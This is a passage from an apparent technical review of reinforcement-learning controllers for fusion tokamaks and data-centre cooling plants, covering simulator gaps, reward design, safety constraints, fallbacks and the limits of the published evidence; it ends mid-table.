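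The sensor model added a time delay and random noise, both estimated from a stretch of steady plasma. The power-supply model had a fixed delay, a fixed bias and an extra offset that changed from run to run. Where the team knew FGE to be inaccurate, it penalised the policy for going there, or stopped the run and gave a large negative reward, rather than trying to repair the physics. It called this learned-region avoidance. Similar stopping rules covered operating limits such as the maximum coil current. All of these measures shape the policy only during training, so once it is running on the machine, other equipment has to enforce any hard limits.

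The controller had to issue a command every 100 microseconds, and signal processing and logging took up half of that. The remaining 50 microseconds limited the size of the control network, which has 266,280 parameters. The critic, used only in training, has 718,337. The team removed the randomness used for exploration during training, compiled the network into machine code and ran an automated benchmark to confirm that it always finished in time.

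A conventional controller formed the plasma and held it steady. At a preset time, 0.0872 seconds into the first test, the control system switched control of all 19 coils to the policy, whose weights were not adjusted afterwards.

### Results on TCV

In the first test, the policy raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm, changed its shape and brought it back for shutdown. The team aimed to keep errors within 5 kiloamperes (kA) for the current and 2 cm for the shape, and the policy stayed well within both limits. The team used the same method for more demanding shapes, with only minor changes to the reward.

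| Plasma | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, full sequence | 0.62 | 0.75 | |
| Highly elongated (1.9) | 1.2 | 1.6 | Elongation 0.018 |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with beam heating | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Negative triangularity (−0.8) | 3.5 | 1.3 | Triangularity 0.070 |
| Snowflake | 0.50 | 0.65 | X-points 3.7 cm |

These are root-mean-square errors. The shape errors come from a reconstruction of the plasma boundary that is accurate to about 1 cm, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 means little. ITER is the large international tokamak under construction in France. An X-point is a place where the magnetic field in the cross-section falls to zero, and a snowflake plasma has two of them close together to spread the exhaust heat. The policy also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds, a configuration for which the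 team had no existing controller.

The heated plasma is the most informative case in the table because heating changes what the FGE simulator does not calculate. The policy had trained on a range of plasma pressures, and it kept control during heating. The team also ran the same policy without heating, and it behaved similarly in the part of the discharge before the heating came on in the other run. This tests repeatability, but with only two runs.

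When the current in a TCV coil reverses direction and the controller commands too little voltage, the power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for an extended period. To prevent this, the team added a reward term that penalised coil currents near zero. The trained policy then applied a higher voltage when the current crossed zero, and the power supplies did not get stuck. This took less effort than modelling the power supplies in detail, but someone had to know about the fault and recognise it as a hazard before training began.

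Some quantities, including the elongation, settled slightly off target because the policy lacks the integral action of a PID controller. The policy has no memory, so it responds to an error that has lasted half a second just as it did when the error first appeared. Degrave and colleagues considered giving it a memory but warned that it might then adapt too closely to the simulator's dynamics.

The 2022 paper reports successful discharges and their errors but not the number of attempts, so readers cannot estimate how often the policy loses the plasma. It does not prove that the policy is robust, leaving that analysis to future work, and it states that the controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For a tokamak that cannot tolerate some kinds of disruption, it recommends a separate protection layer, such as an interlock or a simpler fallback controller. TCV is a good place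 for such experiments partly because it can survive failures that a larger machine could not.

### Better in simulation, worse on the machine

Tracey and colleagues tried to make the TCV policies more accurate. They replaced the reward for matching the shape with a stricter one that still increased when an already small error got smaller. In a simple task, holding one shape steady, this cut the simulated shape error by 65%. They then ran selected policies on TCV.

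| Task and policy | Error in simulation (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady shape, earlier policy | 0.688 | 1.209 | 1.8 |
| Steady shape, updated training | 0.350 | 0.698 | 2.0 |
| Steady shape, stricter reward | 0.178 | 0.863 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake X-points, earlier policy | 3.46 | 3.66 | 1.1 |
| Snowflake X-points, stricter reward | 0.27 | 1.74 | 6.4 |

For the steady shape, the stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. The paper notes that RL policies are known to overfit to imperfect simulators. For this discharge, it tentatively suggests that the plasma's resistance was close to the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter policy may have been less tolerant of that. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge, so ordinary variation between discharges could also explain some of the difference.

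The snowflake rows show why a small ratio is no proof of a good simulator. The earlier policy missed its target by 3.5 cm even in simulation, and a modelling error of a few millimetres hardly showed against that. With the policy's own error nearly gone, most of what remained on TCV was the simulation gap. (The paper puts the improvement on the machine at 59.7%, while its table gives 52%.)

In that snowflake discharge, the plasma began to oscillate vertically, the two X-points kept swapping roles, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The error of 1.74 cm covers only the period before control was lost. The policy had the lowest tracking error on record for a snowflake, the measure its developers were improving, so a safety reviewer who was given only the tracking errors would have preferred it to its predecessor.

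For the steady-state error, the team gave the policy one more input, the average error in the plasma current since the start:

$$\bar e_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i$$

In simulation, this removed much of the bias. It is weaker than a true integral term because, under a constant error, the average settles at the error's value instead of continuing to grow. It therefore doesn't push the policy harder towards the target the longer the error lasts.

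The paper's simulations give a rough idea of how far a task can differ from the one a policy trained on before performance drops. A policy that scored 98.5 out of 100 on its training sequence of shapes scored 97.3 when the target was moved down by 2 cm, 84.7 at 10 cm and 33.5 at 20 cm. An owner could use tests like these to set the limits of an operating envelope, though the limits on the real machine may be tighter.

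### A simulator learned from past discharges

Simulating tearing instabilities from first principles during training takes too much computation, so Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) learned a model of them from DIII-D data in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*. They labelled each moment of past discharges as stable or tearing, then trained a neural network to predict plasma pressure and "tearability" 25 milliseconds ahead. Tearability is the likelihood of a tearing instability, from 0 to 1. The network then served as the simulator for reinforcement learning.

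The policy was a supervisory controller. It received profiles of the plasma's density, temperature, rotation, pressure and magnetic twist, and chose the total power of the heating beams and one aspect of the plasma's shape. DIII-D's existing control system translated these choices into coil currents and individual beam powers. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

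where $\beta_N$ is the normalised plasma pressure, $T$ the predicted tearability and $k$ a threshold. Higher pressure is better for fusion, so the policy earns more by pushing it up, until the predicted tearability reaches $k$ and the reward drops below zero.

Under conventional control at a pressure of 2.3, a comparison discharge developed a tearing instability at 2.6 seconds and disrupted at 3.1. Policies trained with $k = 0.5$ and $k = 0.7$ sustained the plasma until the programmed end of the main phase. The most cautious policy, with $k = 0.2$, did not, and a strong instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The model had forecast it 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy called for less beam power, but the power was already at a minimum that the training had not included. Operators had set that minimum to stop the plasma from dropping into a state with poorer confinement.

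This simulation gap was in the control system, not the plasma physics. A limit elsewhere in the control system overrode the policy's commands. Training had never included that limit, so the policy had not learned to act earlier or to use the plasma's shape instead. Any plant with limits on its setpoints can have the same problem. The simulator needs to include the limiters, interlocks and manual restrictions between the policy and the equipment.

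A second RL discharge disrupted after the machine lost control of the plasma current, which according to the paper had nothing to do with the policy. Two of the four RL-controlled discharges described in detail ended in disruption. Before the policy took over, every discharge in the session except one low-pressure reference had disrupted. The comparison therefore favours RL, but the operators ran few shots and deliberately chose difficult conditions.

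Some of the other evidence is circular. The paper shows tearability staying just under the threshold during the successful discharge, and reports that the policy lowered tearability in 98.6% of unstable cases drawn from old data. Both results come from the same learned model that supplied the policy's reward in training. If the model is wrong about some kind of plasma, the policy will be wrong there too, and these results will not reveal the error. The survival of the real plasma is independent evidence, but it comes from only a few discharges.

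### Magnetic control on DIII-D and EXL-50U

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied RL to magnetic control of DIII-D, a task closer to the one on TCV. The policy replaced the usual shape controller, took in raw magnetic measurements and commanded 18 coils every 250 microseconds. Their simulator, NSFsim, uses the force-balance equation and, unlike FGE, also models how heat moves outward through the plasma.

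The team trained two generations of policy that differed mainly in how the training simulations randomised the plasma. In the first, each simulated run began at a random central temperature between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts, and the plasma then cooled because the simulation had no beam heating. In the second, the team multiplied measured temperature and density profiles by a random factor of up to 4 and held the scaled profiles constant through the run.

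That choice determined how the policies performed under heating. One first-generation policy controlled a discharge with more heating than its reference case. It held the plasma's centre in place, but the total current in its coils was 15% too low, and the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Another, trained on a low-confinement plasma with only brief beam pulses, kept control of a strongly heated, high-confinement plasma, but with larger errors that disappeared when the beams were turned off. With the second-generation policies, changes in beam power had no visible effect on the plasma's position.

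With one of the second-generation policies, the mean deviation of the plasma boundary was mostly under 1.2 cm over 11 discharges. The X-point was typically off by 4 cm vertically and 0.4 cm horizontally. The errors clustered around a nonzero value, and the researchers concluded that the mismatch between the simulator and the machine was the main limit on precision. In particular, training had not controlled the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which affects the X-point's position. These statistics use only the last 100 milliseconds of each period under RL control, so they describe the settled state and exclude the moments after takeover.

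The policy also issued commands four times as often on the machine as in training, every 0.25 milliseconds instead of every millisecond. The experiments still worked, perhaps because the policy reacts only to the current measurements and has no internal clock.

Xing and colleagues gave their policy a narrower task, controlling only the vertical position of the plasma on EXL-50U through one coil voltage, which makes it easy to compare with a conventional controller. In a simulated test on a discharge it had not trained on, plain RL used about a third less voltage than PID but had roughly twice the accumulated tracking error. Adding an integral term outside the network cut that error to less than half of PID's. Integral action is an old remedy for model error, and it worked on this learned controller too, without the network having to learn about the mismatch.

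On the machine, the frozen policy ran in fixed time windows, with the ordinary control system in charge before and after. It kept the plasma stable during those windows in more than ten discharges. In the seven that the paper presents as representative, the typical error was 1 to 5 mm, about the same as with PID, and the policy drove the coil less hard.

The same paper also reports how often the machine fails under its normal controllers, which most of this literature omits. Of 251 discharges in an earlier campaign, 95 disrupted, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions, or 29% of all discharges. This rate is not directly comparable with the learned controller's more than ten clean windows, because a window is shorter than a discharge and the researchers chose which discharges to use. A fair comparison would alternate learned and conventional controllers on the same type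 of plasma for the same length of time, and count every attempt.

Most of the experience also comes from one part of the discharge. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) notes that most RL work either controls a plasma that is already in its target configuration or prepares commands in advance. The first TCV test changed the plasma's configuration during the run, but a conventional controller created the plasma in every TCV experiment.

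### Planning offline instead of controlling live

Shutting a discharge down safely is difficult because lowering the current pushes the plasma towards several instabilities at once. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used RL beforehand to plan how the current, the shape and the heating should change during this phase. They then programmed the plan by hand into TCV's conventional control system, rather than connecting a policy to the machine.

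Their simulator combines simple physics, such as an energy balance, with small neural networks for the parts that are hard to calculate. The team trained it on 311 past discharges, of which only five came near the high-pressure conditions of interest. It can simulate about 10,000 shutdowns per second on one graphics processor, whereas FGE takes hours to simulate one second of plasma. This speed let the team test each plan against many random disturbances. The reward penalised a plan whenever the chance of crossing a stability limit exceeded 5%.

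In a discharge that followed an early plan, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the planned value. This error made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster, and the plasma was lost. In the simulations, the gap had always matched the plan exactly. The team added random gap errors to the training, and the new plan kept more of the plasma's width, which brought its outer edge closer to the stabilising wall. In a later discharge, similar gap errors occurred and the instability hardly changed.

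After that, five consecutive discharges ended at low current and low energy. Two of them started from 170 kA instead of 140 kA, a condition for which the team had no shutdown data. One of those two survived an unplanned loss of beam power. The experiment had only nine discharges, and the team used two of them to track down an old software fault. The team urges caution about the statistics.

Wang and colleagues argue that offline design of this kind is easier to apply to safety-critical tokamaks than real-time RL. Their strongest practical point is that an engineer can plot the resulting plan, compare it with the limits and reject it before the discharge, which is impossible with a network that reacts to 92 measurements as they arrive. The plans were also fairly simple, and they suspect that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones. If so, most of the benefit came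 from the fast simulator, and the owner of a new machine could get that benefit without putting a neural network in the control loop.

The argument for real-time RL is that it can respond to events, unlike a precomputed plan. Subbotin and colleagues point out that a trained policy takes only a few matrix operations to run, handles nonlinear behaviour and does not need the slow calculation normally used to work out the plasma's shape. They expect this to be useful in power plants, where shielding will leave room for fewer sensors and coils. They also see a safety benefit in domain randomisation, because the training ranges define exactly which plasmas the policy is meant for. The plant can treat anything outside those ranges as a failure and trigger its protection system.

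One weakness in that last argument is that the ranges are for quantities, such as the temperature at the centre of the plasma, that the paper itself describes as rarely available in real time. A protection system cannot trip on a quantity it cannot measure. When the first-generation policy ran with more heating than in its reference case, the plasma drifted towards the wall while control of its centre still looked good.

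The two approaches compete less than they seem to, because an elongated plasma needs corrections within a millisecond and an offline plan cannot supply them. Wang and colleagues therefore still relied on feedback from the conventional controller. They acknowledge that some events may require adjusting the plan during the discharge or switching between plans from a library. They have shown that learning can contribute without taking over the fast loop. This arrangement is easier to justify for a machine that cannot tolerate a disruption, although their own lost plasma shows that an offline plan is subject to its simulator's errors, just as a learned policy is.

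### SPARC

This choice will matter next at SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts to produce more fusion power than it takes to heat the plasma. One of Wang's co-authors works at the company. In October 2025, Commonwealth and Google DeepMind announced a research partnership around TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator. TORAX calculates how heat, particles and current move through the plasma, which FGE leaves out. The partners said they would use it to look for good operating plans before SPARC's first discharge, and would also explore RL for real-time control. In January 2026, Commonwealth reported installing the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets and was aiming to start the machine in 2027.

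Every experiment above relied on data from past discharges, which a new tokamak does not have. The TCV team took its randomisation ranges from old data, Seo and colleagues learned their whole simulator from it, and Xing and colleagues used it to correct their sensor model. Degrave and colleagues expect the design documents of a new machine to supply the coil positions and electrical properties, but someone still has to determine how much the plasma will vary.

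Wang and colleagues propose starting at low power, where a disruption does little harm, and retraining after each batch of discharges as the power increases. On TCV, retraining the model and the plans took under ten hours. Each increase in power would still go beyond the existing data, and they cite JET, a large European tokamak, where raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

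## Learning from operating data in data-centre and building cooling

Unlike a new tokamak, a cooling plant usually has months or years of recorded operation but seldom a good simulator, because every site has its own pipework, equipment and heat load. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) had no accurate simulator of the two plants they controlled. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) considered simulators of server rooms costly to build and still too far from the real rooms. Both teams instead trained their controllers on data from the real facilities.

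An operating log records the sensor readings, the existing controller's commands and the readings that followed. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed log without trying any actions on the plant, so training cannot harm the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the analyst cannot change the choices that produced the log. The log may therefore contain no evidence about the actions the new policy will prefer.

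### What a log leaves out

The data hall from the earlier example shows the problem in its purest form. Suppose that the servers' heat $q$ varies, and that the existing controller always matches it exactly by setting $u = q/1.3$. The temperature then never changes. An engineer who fits the model

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = k\,(q_t - 1.3\,u_t)$$

to the log will find that every value of $k$ fits perfectly. The true value is 1, but $k = 0$ (cooling has no effect) and $k = -1$ (cooling warms the hall) fit just as well. A year of data can't separate them, while a single step with the cooling turned down would. If the fit happens to give $k = 0$, the cheapest plan that keeps the predicted temperature within limits is to switch the cooling off.

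Real controllers lag and overshoot, so real logs contain some information about the effect of each command. There may not be much of it. (Seo and colleagues also learned from past operation at DIII-D, but a research tokamak runs many different experiments, and a cooling plant mostly repeats itself.)

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty of its own. Many methods estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ by moving it towards

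$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum tends to select whichever action the network overrates most. If the action is in the log, the recorded outcome corrects the estimate. If it isn't, nothing does, and later updates copy the error back to earlier states. An ordinary RL policy would try the overrated action in training and learn that it was bad, but an offline policy first tries it on the real plant.

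Most offline methods keep the policy close to the logged actions or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. Zhan and colleagues argue that strict versions of these methods are too conservative when data are scarce. A policy that copies the old controller is about as safe as that controller, but it also uses about as much energy.

### Three hours of exploration against a week of logs

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google measured how much the source of the data matters. They regulated the air on a large server floor by setting the fan speeds and water valves of several dozen air handlers every 30 seconds. They fitted a linear model to data and used it for model predictive control, an approach they describe as model-based reinforcement learning.

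They trained three versions of the model. The first used three hours of exploration data, collected while every fan and valve setting drifted at random. The second used a week of logs from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data. The third used three hours of data from a controller that always chose the best settings according to its current predictions. Each model then controlled the floor's cooling for about a day.

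| Training data | Control cost, when close to target | Control cost, all data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 115.9 |
| 1 week of PID logs | 117.9 | 116.6 |
| 3 hours without exploration | 140.4 | 139.9 |

The cost is an index of fan power and water use. The controller trained on logs also deviated furthest from its targets. Lazic and colleagues suggest this happened because the PID loops kept the supplied air a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water, so a model could learn that relationship without learning what the valves do.

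The cost advantage of exploration data over logs nearly disappears in the last column, which includes the periods when the controllers were off target. Each controller was also tested for only one day, and the incoming water was warmer during the third test. It is safer to conclude that three hours of varied data did at least as well as a week of routine data. One reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) went further, concluding that historical data might harm control.

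The controller has to explore on a working server floor. The team limited each fan and valve to a range taken from past operation and capped the change per step. The paper describes only these limits on commands, and doesn't say whether the team also monitored the temperature at critical points during exploration. This matters because settings that are each within their past range can still provide too little cooling in combination. The controller also used the median reading of each group of sensors, which makes it robust to a failed sensor but can hide one overheating rack.

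The best version cut the dollar cost of running the air handlers by about 9% compared with the PID controllers. The team expected part of this saving to come from running slightly closer to the temperature limit.

### From advice to direct control at Google

By then, Google had been applying neural networks to another part of its cooling, the plant that supplies the cold water, for several years. In 2016, the networks only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out themselves. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, cite the result as a 40% reduction in cooling energy. They say cooling usually takes 30 to 40% of a data centre's electricity, and at that share the reduction would save 12 to 16% of the total. Google's sites were already efficient, so the overall saving there was probably smaller.

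Lazic and colleagues' 2018 paper credits DeepMind with the 40% improvement. Jadhav and Liu wrongly write that it criticised the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. That criticism still has some merit, because Google published little data. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of the later work was also unpublished.

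The operators found the recommendations useful but said carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that the system now controlled cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of actions. The software picks the combination that minimises predicted energy use while satisfying its safety constraints and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again before acting.

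Under direct control, operators no longer approved each action. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, which are given below with the failure each most plausibly addresses.

| Mechanism | Failure addressed |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which discards low-confidence actions | Poor predictions in unfamiliar conditions |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site | An unsafe command, or a fault in the cloud software |
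| Continuous monitoring for constraint violations | A violation that nobody notices |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation | Continued running outside the limits |
| Smooth transfer during failover | A sudden change that upsets the equipment |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A lost connection |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | No controller once the AI has gone |
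| Human override at any time | Whatever the automatic checks miss |

Uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification are the automatic checks that act before a command reaches the equipment, while failover acts after a violation. That delay is tolerable in a plant that warms over minutes, but failover would not help against the vertical instability of a tokamak plasma, which develops too quickly.

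Gamble and Gao also kept the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Experience within the old range provides little evidence about how the system will behave in each newly added part. Gamble and Gao describe the system as operating safely and dependably, but give no constraint values, temperatures or number of failovers.

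Gamble and Gao are more specific about energy, which they measure as the electrical power needed per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed), compared with the period before AI control. The improvement grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. They credit the additional data, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from changes in the weather, the load or the equipment, and they mention that the system learned to exploit winter conditions.

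### Reinforcement learning, or prediction plus optimisation

It is unclear from public sources whether this was reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term. They describe networks that predict the results of actions and a search for the best action, which is close to model predictive control (MPC) with a neural network as the model. Lazic and colleagues cite the earlier Google work in a list of MPC applications. But Luo and colleagues, whose team included people from DeepMind and Google, say that their "core RL algorithm" is similar to the one in Google's data centres.

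The system's structure matters more for assurance than its name. In both accounts, it searches through candidate actions, whereas the TCV policy was a trained network that issued commands directly. As with MPC, its limits on future temperatures are only as reliable as its predictions, which here come from trained networks.

### The Trane experiments

Luo and colleagues ran live experiments in 2021 with Trane, which supplies building control systems. They controlled two chiller plants, one for a university campus and one for a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Their paper gives much more detail than Google's announcement, including what went wrong.

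The controller, BCOOLER, reads 50 measurements every five minutes and sets 12 quantities, such as chilled-water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. It must satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later measurements. At each step it generates about 100,000 candidate actions, all of which satisfy the action constraints, but it has to predict which will also meet the 24 measurement constraints.

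Ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes for each candidate, along with the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement will reach. For a measurement $c$ with upper limit $b_c$, BCOOLER keeps an action only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le b_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation and $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose that the water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) and that the mean prediction is 44.6 °F. The action passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 °F and fails if it is 0.6 °F. Among the survivors, BCOOLER normally picks the one with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ is energy, so it also avoids actions whose energy use is uncertain.

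In 5% of steps, about 14 a day, the controller favours actions that look promising but uncertain, to collect more informative data. These exploratory actions must still pass the constraint filter.

The filter measures how much the ten networks disagree, so it can miss an error they all share. The networks have the same structure and learn from the same data, differing only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the data. The log they learn from covered less than a year, and the existing controller followed fixed rules that repeated many of the same settings. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on this log often ignored the actions and predicted from the state of the plant, yet still had good accuracy scores. If all ten networks ignore the water setpoint, they will agree closely about its effect, and the filter will let any setpoint through.

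The accuracy scores could not reveal this, so the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. Each test changes one action in a recorded situation and compares the predicted effect with the expected one. For example, running two chillers where one is enough should raise the predicted energy use. The team combined a few dozen such relationships into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. The team then cut the inputs to those that mattered most, which improved the test scores even where ordinary prediction error got worse.

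Some effects were still missing, including that of the condenser pumps, which use a lot of power. The team eventually trained only on data that BCOOLER had generated, and discarded about ten times as much from the old controller. BCOOLER is therefore only partly an example of offline RL, because it learned largely by running two occupied sites. The team also retrained it every day, so the controller changed slightly from one day to the next.

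### Constraints that the managers had never written down

Deciding on the 83 constraints took long discussions. Facility managers can judge whether a given situation is acceptable, but none had ever had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. The first lists contained contradictions, and at some steps no action satisfied all the constraints. The team also found sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraint definitions. A limit of 45, meant in Fahrenheit, would give no protection on a sensor that reports in Celsius.

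When BCOOLER had no permitted action left, it returned control to the existing rule-based controller. Control also reverted automatically if a constraint was violated by more than a set tolerance. DeepMind or Trane could switch BCOOLER off at any time, but only a person at Trane could switch it back on. The building management system had its own safety checks and could alter a command before it reached the equipment.

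An empty list of actions more often meant conflicting constraints or a software fault than danger, so the team and Trane repaired the constraints. They also relaxed some constraints after noticing that the old controller regularly took actions forbidden to BCOOLER. This is reasonable evidence that a limit was too tight, but a safety case would need a record of each change and the reason for it. An action may have been justified in the situation where the old controller took it, but not in every situation where BCOOLER would take it.

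The team used hand-written rules, rather than the networks, to choose how many chillers to run. To protect the machines, no chiller could start or stop more than once in two hours, so this choice required looking two hours ahead, well beyond the 15-minute predictions. Keeping the choice away from the networks removed the most obvious way for a learned controller to wear out a chiller.

BCOOLER also learned to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. In some cases, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. A chiller set to 45 °F then delivered water at 43 °F by the main sensor, so BCOOLER set it to 47 °F and saved energy without breaking the limit. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, but if the main sensor is the faulty one, the water is too warm. And if a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the 47 °F setting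 immediately puts the supply 2 °F over the limit, where it stays until the networks learn the new relationship or the fallback takes over. Luo and colleagues observed jumps of this kind after recalibration, though they do not report that one caused a violation.

### Alternating days

To measure the savings, the team let BCOOLER and the existing controller run the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. They left out the two hours after every handover, compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load, and weighted the differences by how often each condition occurred. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is a much fairer test than Google's comparison with past performance. The engineers had improved the existing controller before the trial, so the savings compared with a typical plant might be larger.

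The savings increased during the trial, possibly because of more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather, but the experiment could not separate these explanations. The team also could not tell which of its many fixes had helped, because testing them one at a time would have taken too long. BCOOLER saved least in hot weather with a high load, when the equipment ran near full capacity and left few options. A cooling plant also has the least spare capacity to recover from a mistake in those conditions.

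Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER satisfied the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as the controller it replaced, which is a useful but modest result. Both controllers violated some limits that the managers had set too tight. The researchers state that small violations were permissible and that it was impossible to guarantee there would be none.

### Offline learning in a production data centre

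Zhan and colleagues stayed closer to the definition of offline RL. Their policy sets the fan speed and valve opening of each air-cooling unit in a commercial server room. With 11 units, it chooses 22 actions based on about 80 measurements. The training data came from conventional controllers and covered a narrow range of behaviour.

To get more out of the data, one method builds physical knowledge into the network that models the room. The network links each sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units. It must also be symmetric in time, so if the model predicts a change forwards, its reverse model must predict the opposite change backwards. During training, the method penalises a policy for departing from the logged data or for choosing actions where the forward and reverse predictions disagree. The policy therefore has some freedom to depart from the data where the predictions agree. However,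 these predictions can agree and still be wrong about a valve position that the old controllers never used.

Safety enters through the reward. For every sensor in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in air, the reward loses a multiple of

$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,T - \rho}\big),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the safety threshold. The penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above. Because it starts to rise before the limit, it encourages a margin, which the simple penalty in the data hall did not. It is still a penalty that energy savings can outweigh. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so slowing a fan by 20% nearly halves its power, and the weights in the reward decide how much warmth that is worth. The penalties also add up over sensors. One sensor at five degrees over the threshold costs about the same as seven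 sensors exactly on it.

The experiments in the production data centre totalled 2,000 hours and cut cooling energy by 14 to 21%. Zhan and colleagues report no violation of any safety or operational constraint. They built a separate test room, with 22 servers and a single cooling unit, for comparisons that might cause violations, because these would be unacceptable in a commercial data centre.

A clean record of 2,000 hours is worth having, but it supports only a weak claim about rare events. If violations came at random at an average rate of one every 667 hours, a run of this length would still have a 5% chance of showing none. To support a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the line at which HSE starts to treat a control system as safety-related, with the same confidence, the system would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. (A rack that is briefly too warm is also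 a much milder event than the dangerous failures HSE has in mind.)

### Replaying a supercomputer's year

Two studies from 2026 use the 2023 cooling logs of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, without letting a learned controller operate the plant. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) trains a model to predict how much power the cooling and other supporting equipment normally draws in given conditions. The study counts anything above that as waste, then replays the year with small changes to the settings. It never raises the water temperature by more than 1.5 °C or cuts the flow in any loop by more than 10%, so each proposed setting stays close to one the plant has already used.

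The waste came to about 85 megawatt-hours, only 1 or 2% of what the supporting equipment uses in a year, and the changes would have recovered up to 96% of the waste. The digital-twin study by the same two researchers, built on equations for heat and flow, estimates a saving of 27.8% from the same year of operation, even with limits on how fast the pumps and temperatures may change. The two percentages may not cover exactly the same equipment, but much of the difference comes from constant overpumping, which a model will treat as normal if it learns what is normal from the log. In the physical model, Frontier was pumping 2.9 times as much water as it needed to stay within its thermal limits.

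The replay can suggest where energy might be saved, but it cannot show how close the plant would come to overheating. It reduces the water flow while keeping the temperature of the water returning from the computers at its recorded value. With the same computing load and less water, the real return temperature would rise. The digital twin does calculate the return temperature. Neither study changed anything on the live plant.

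### What the cases published about safety

Tests on real equipment are uncommon in this field. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a review from September 2026, examined 28 studies of control methods. It found that 18 relied on simulation alone and five used physical hardware or a production site. The review classified the papers by their abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

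| Case | Time on the real plant | Saving, and compared with what | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Nine months charted | About 30%, against past performance | A statement that the system operates safely |
| Lazic and colleagues | About a day per controller | About 9% of cost, against a week of PID control | Spread of temperatures and pressures around their targets |
| Luo and colleagues | Three months at each of two sites, on alternate days | 9% and 13%, against the existing controller | How often each constraint held, for both controllers |
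| Zhan and colleagues | 2,000 hours in total | 14 to 21% of cooling energy | No violations reported |

The percentages are not directly comparable because they refer to different equipment and baselines, and one refers to money. The safety results vary even more, from a general assurance to a record for each constraint, and the largest published saving comes with the least information about safety.

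Time within limits can hide one severe excursion, as the average constraint did in the data hall, so an owner would also want to know the highest temperature reached and how long each excursion lasted.

The number of hand-backs would be just as useful, because each one is a demand on the fallback controller. Google and the Trane team both describe how control returns to the old rules, and Luo and colleagues explain why, but neither account includes a count.

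## Testing a controller before it takes over

Google's neural networks generated recommendations for operators for about two years before controlling cooling equipment directly. An owner planning a similarly gradual handover would normally use five stages: simulation, hardware in the loop, shadow mode, limited live control and full authority. Each stage exposes the controller to something missing from the previous one.

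*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a staged plan for introducing learned controllers in liquid-cooled data centres. Its software simulates the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer so that researchers can train controllers on it. Operators would first train a policy in the simulator, together with guardrails that keep it within thermal and power limits. They would then try it on a small physical cooling rig, run it in shadow mode at a real data centre, and finally give it supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. The published results all come from the simulator, and the plan gives no durations or pass marks for any stage.

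| Stage | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
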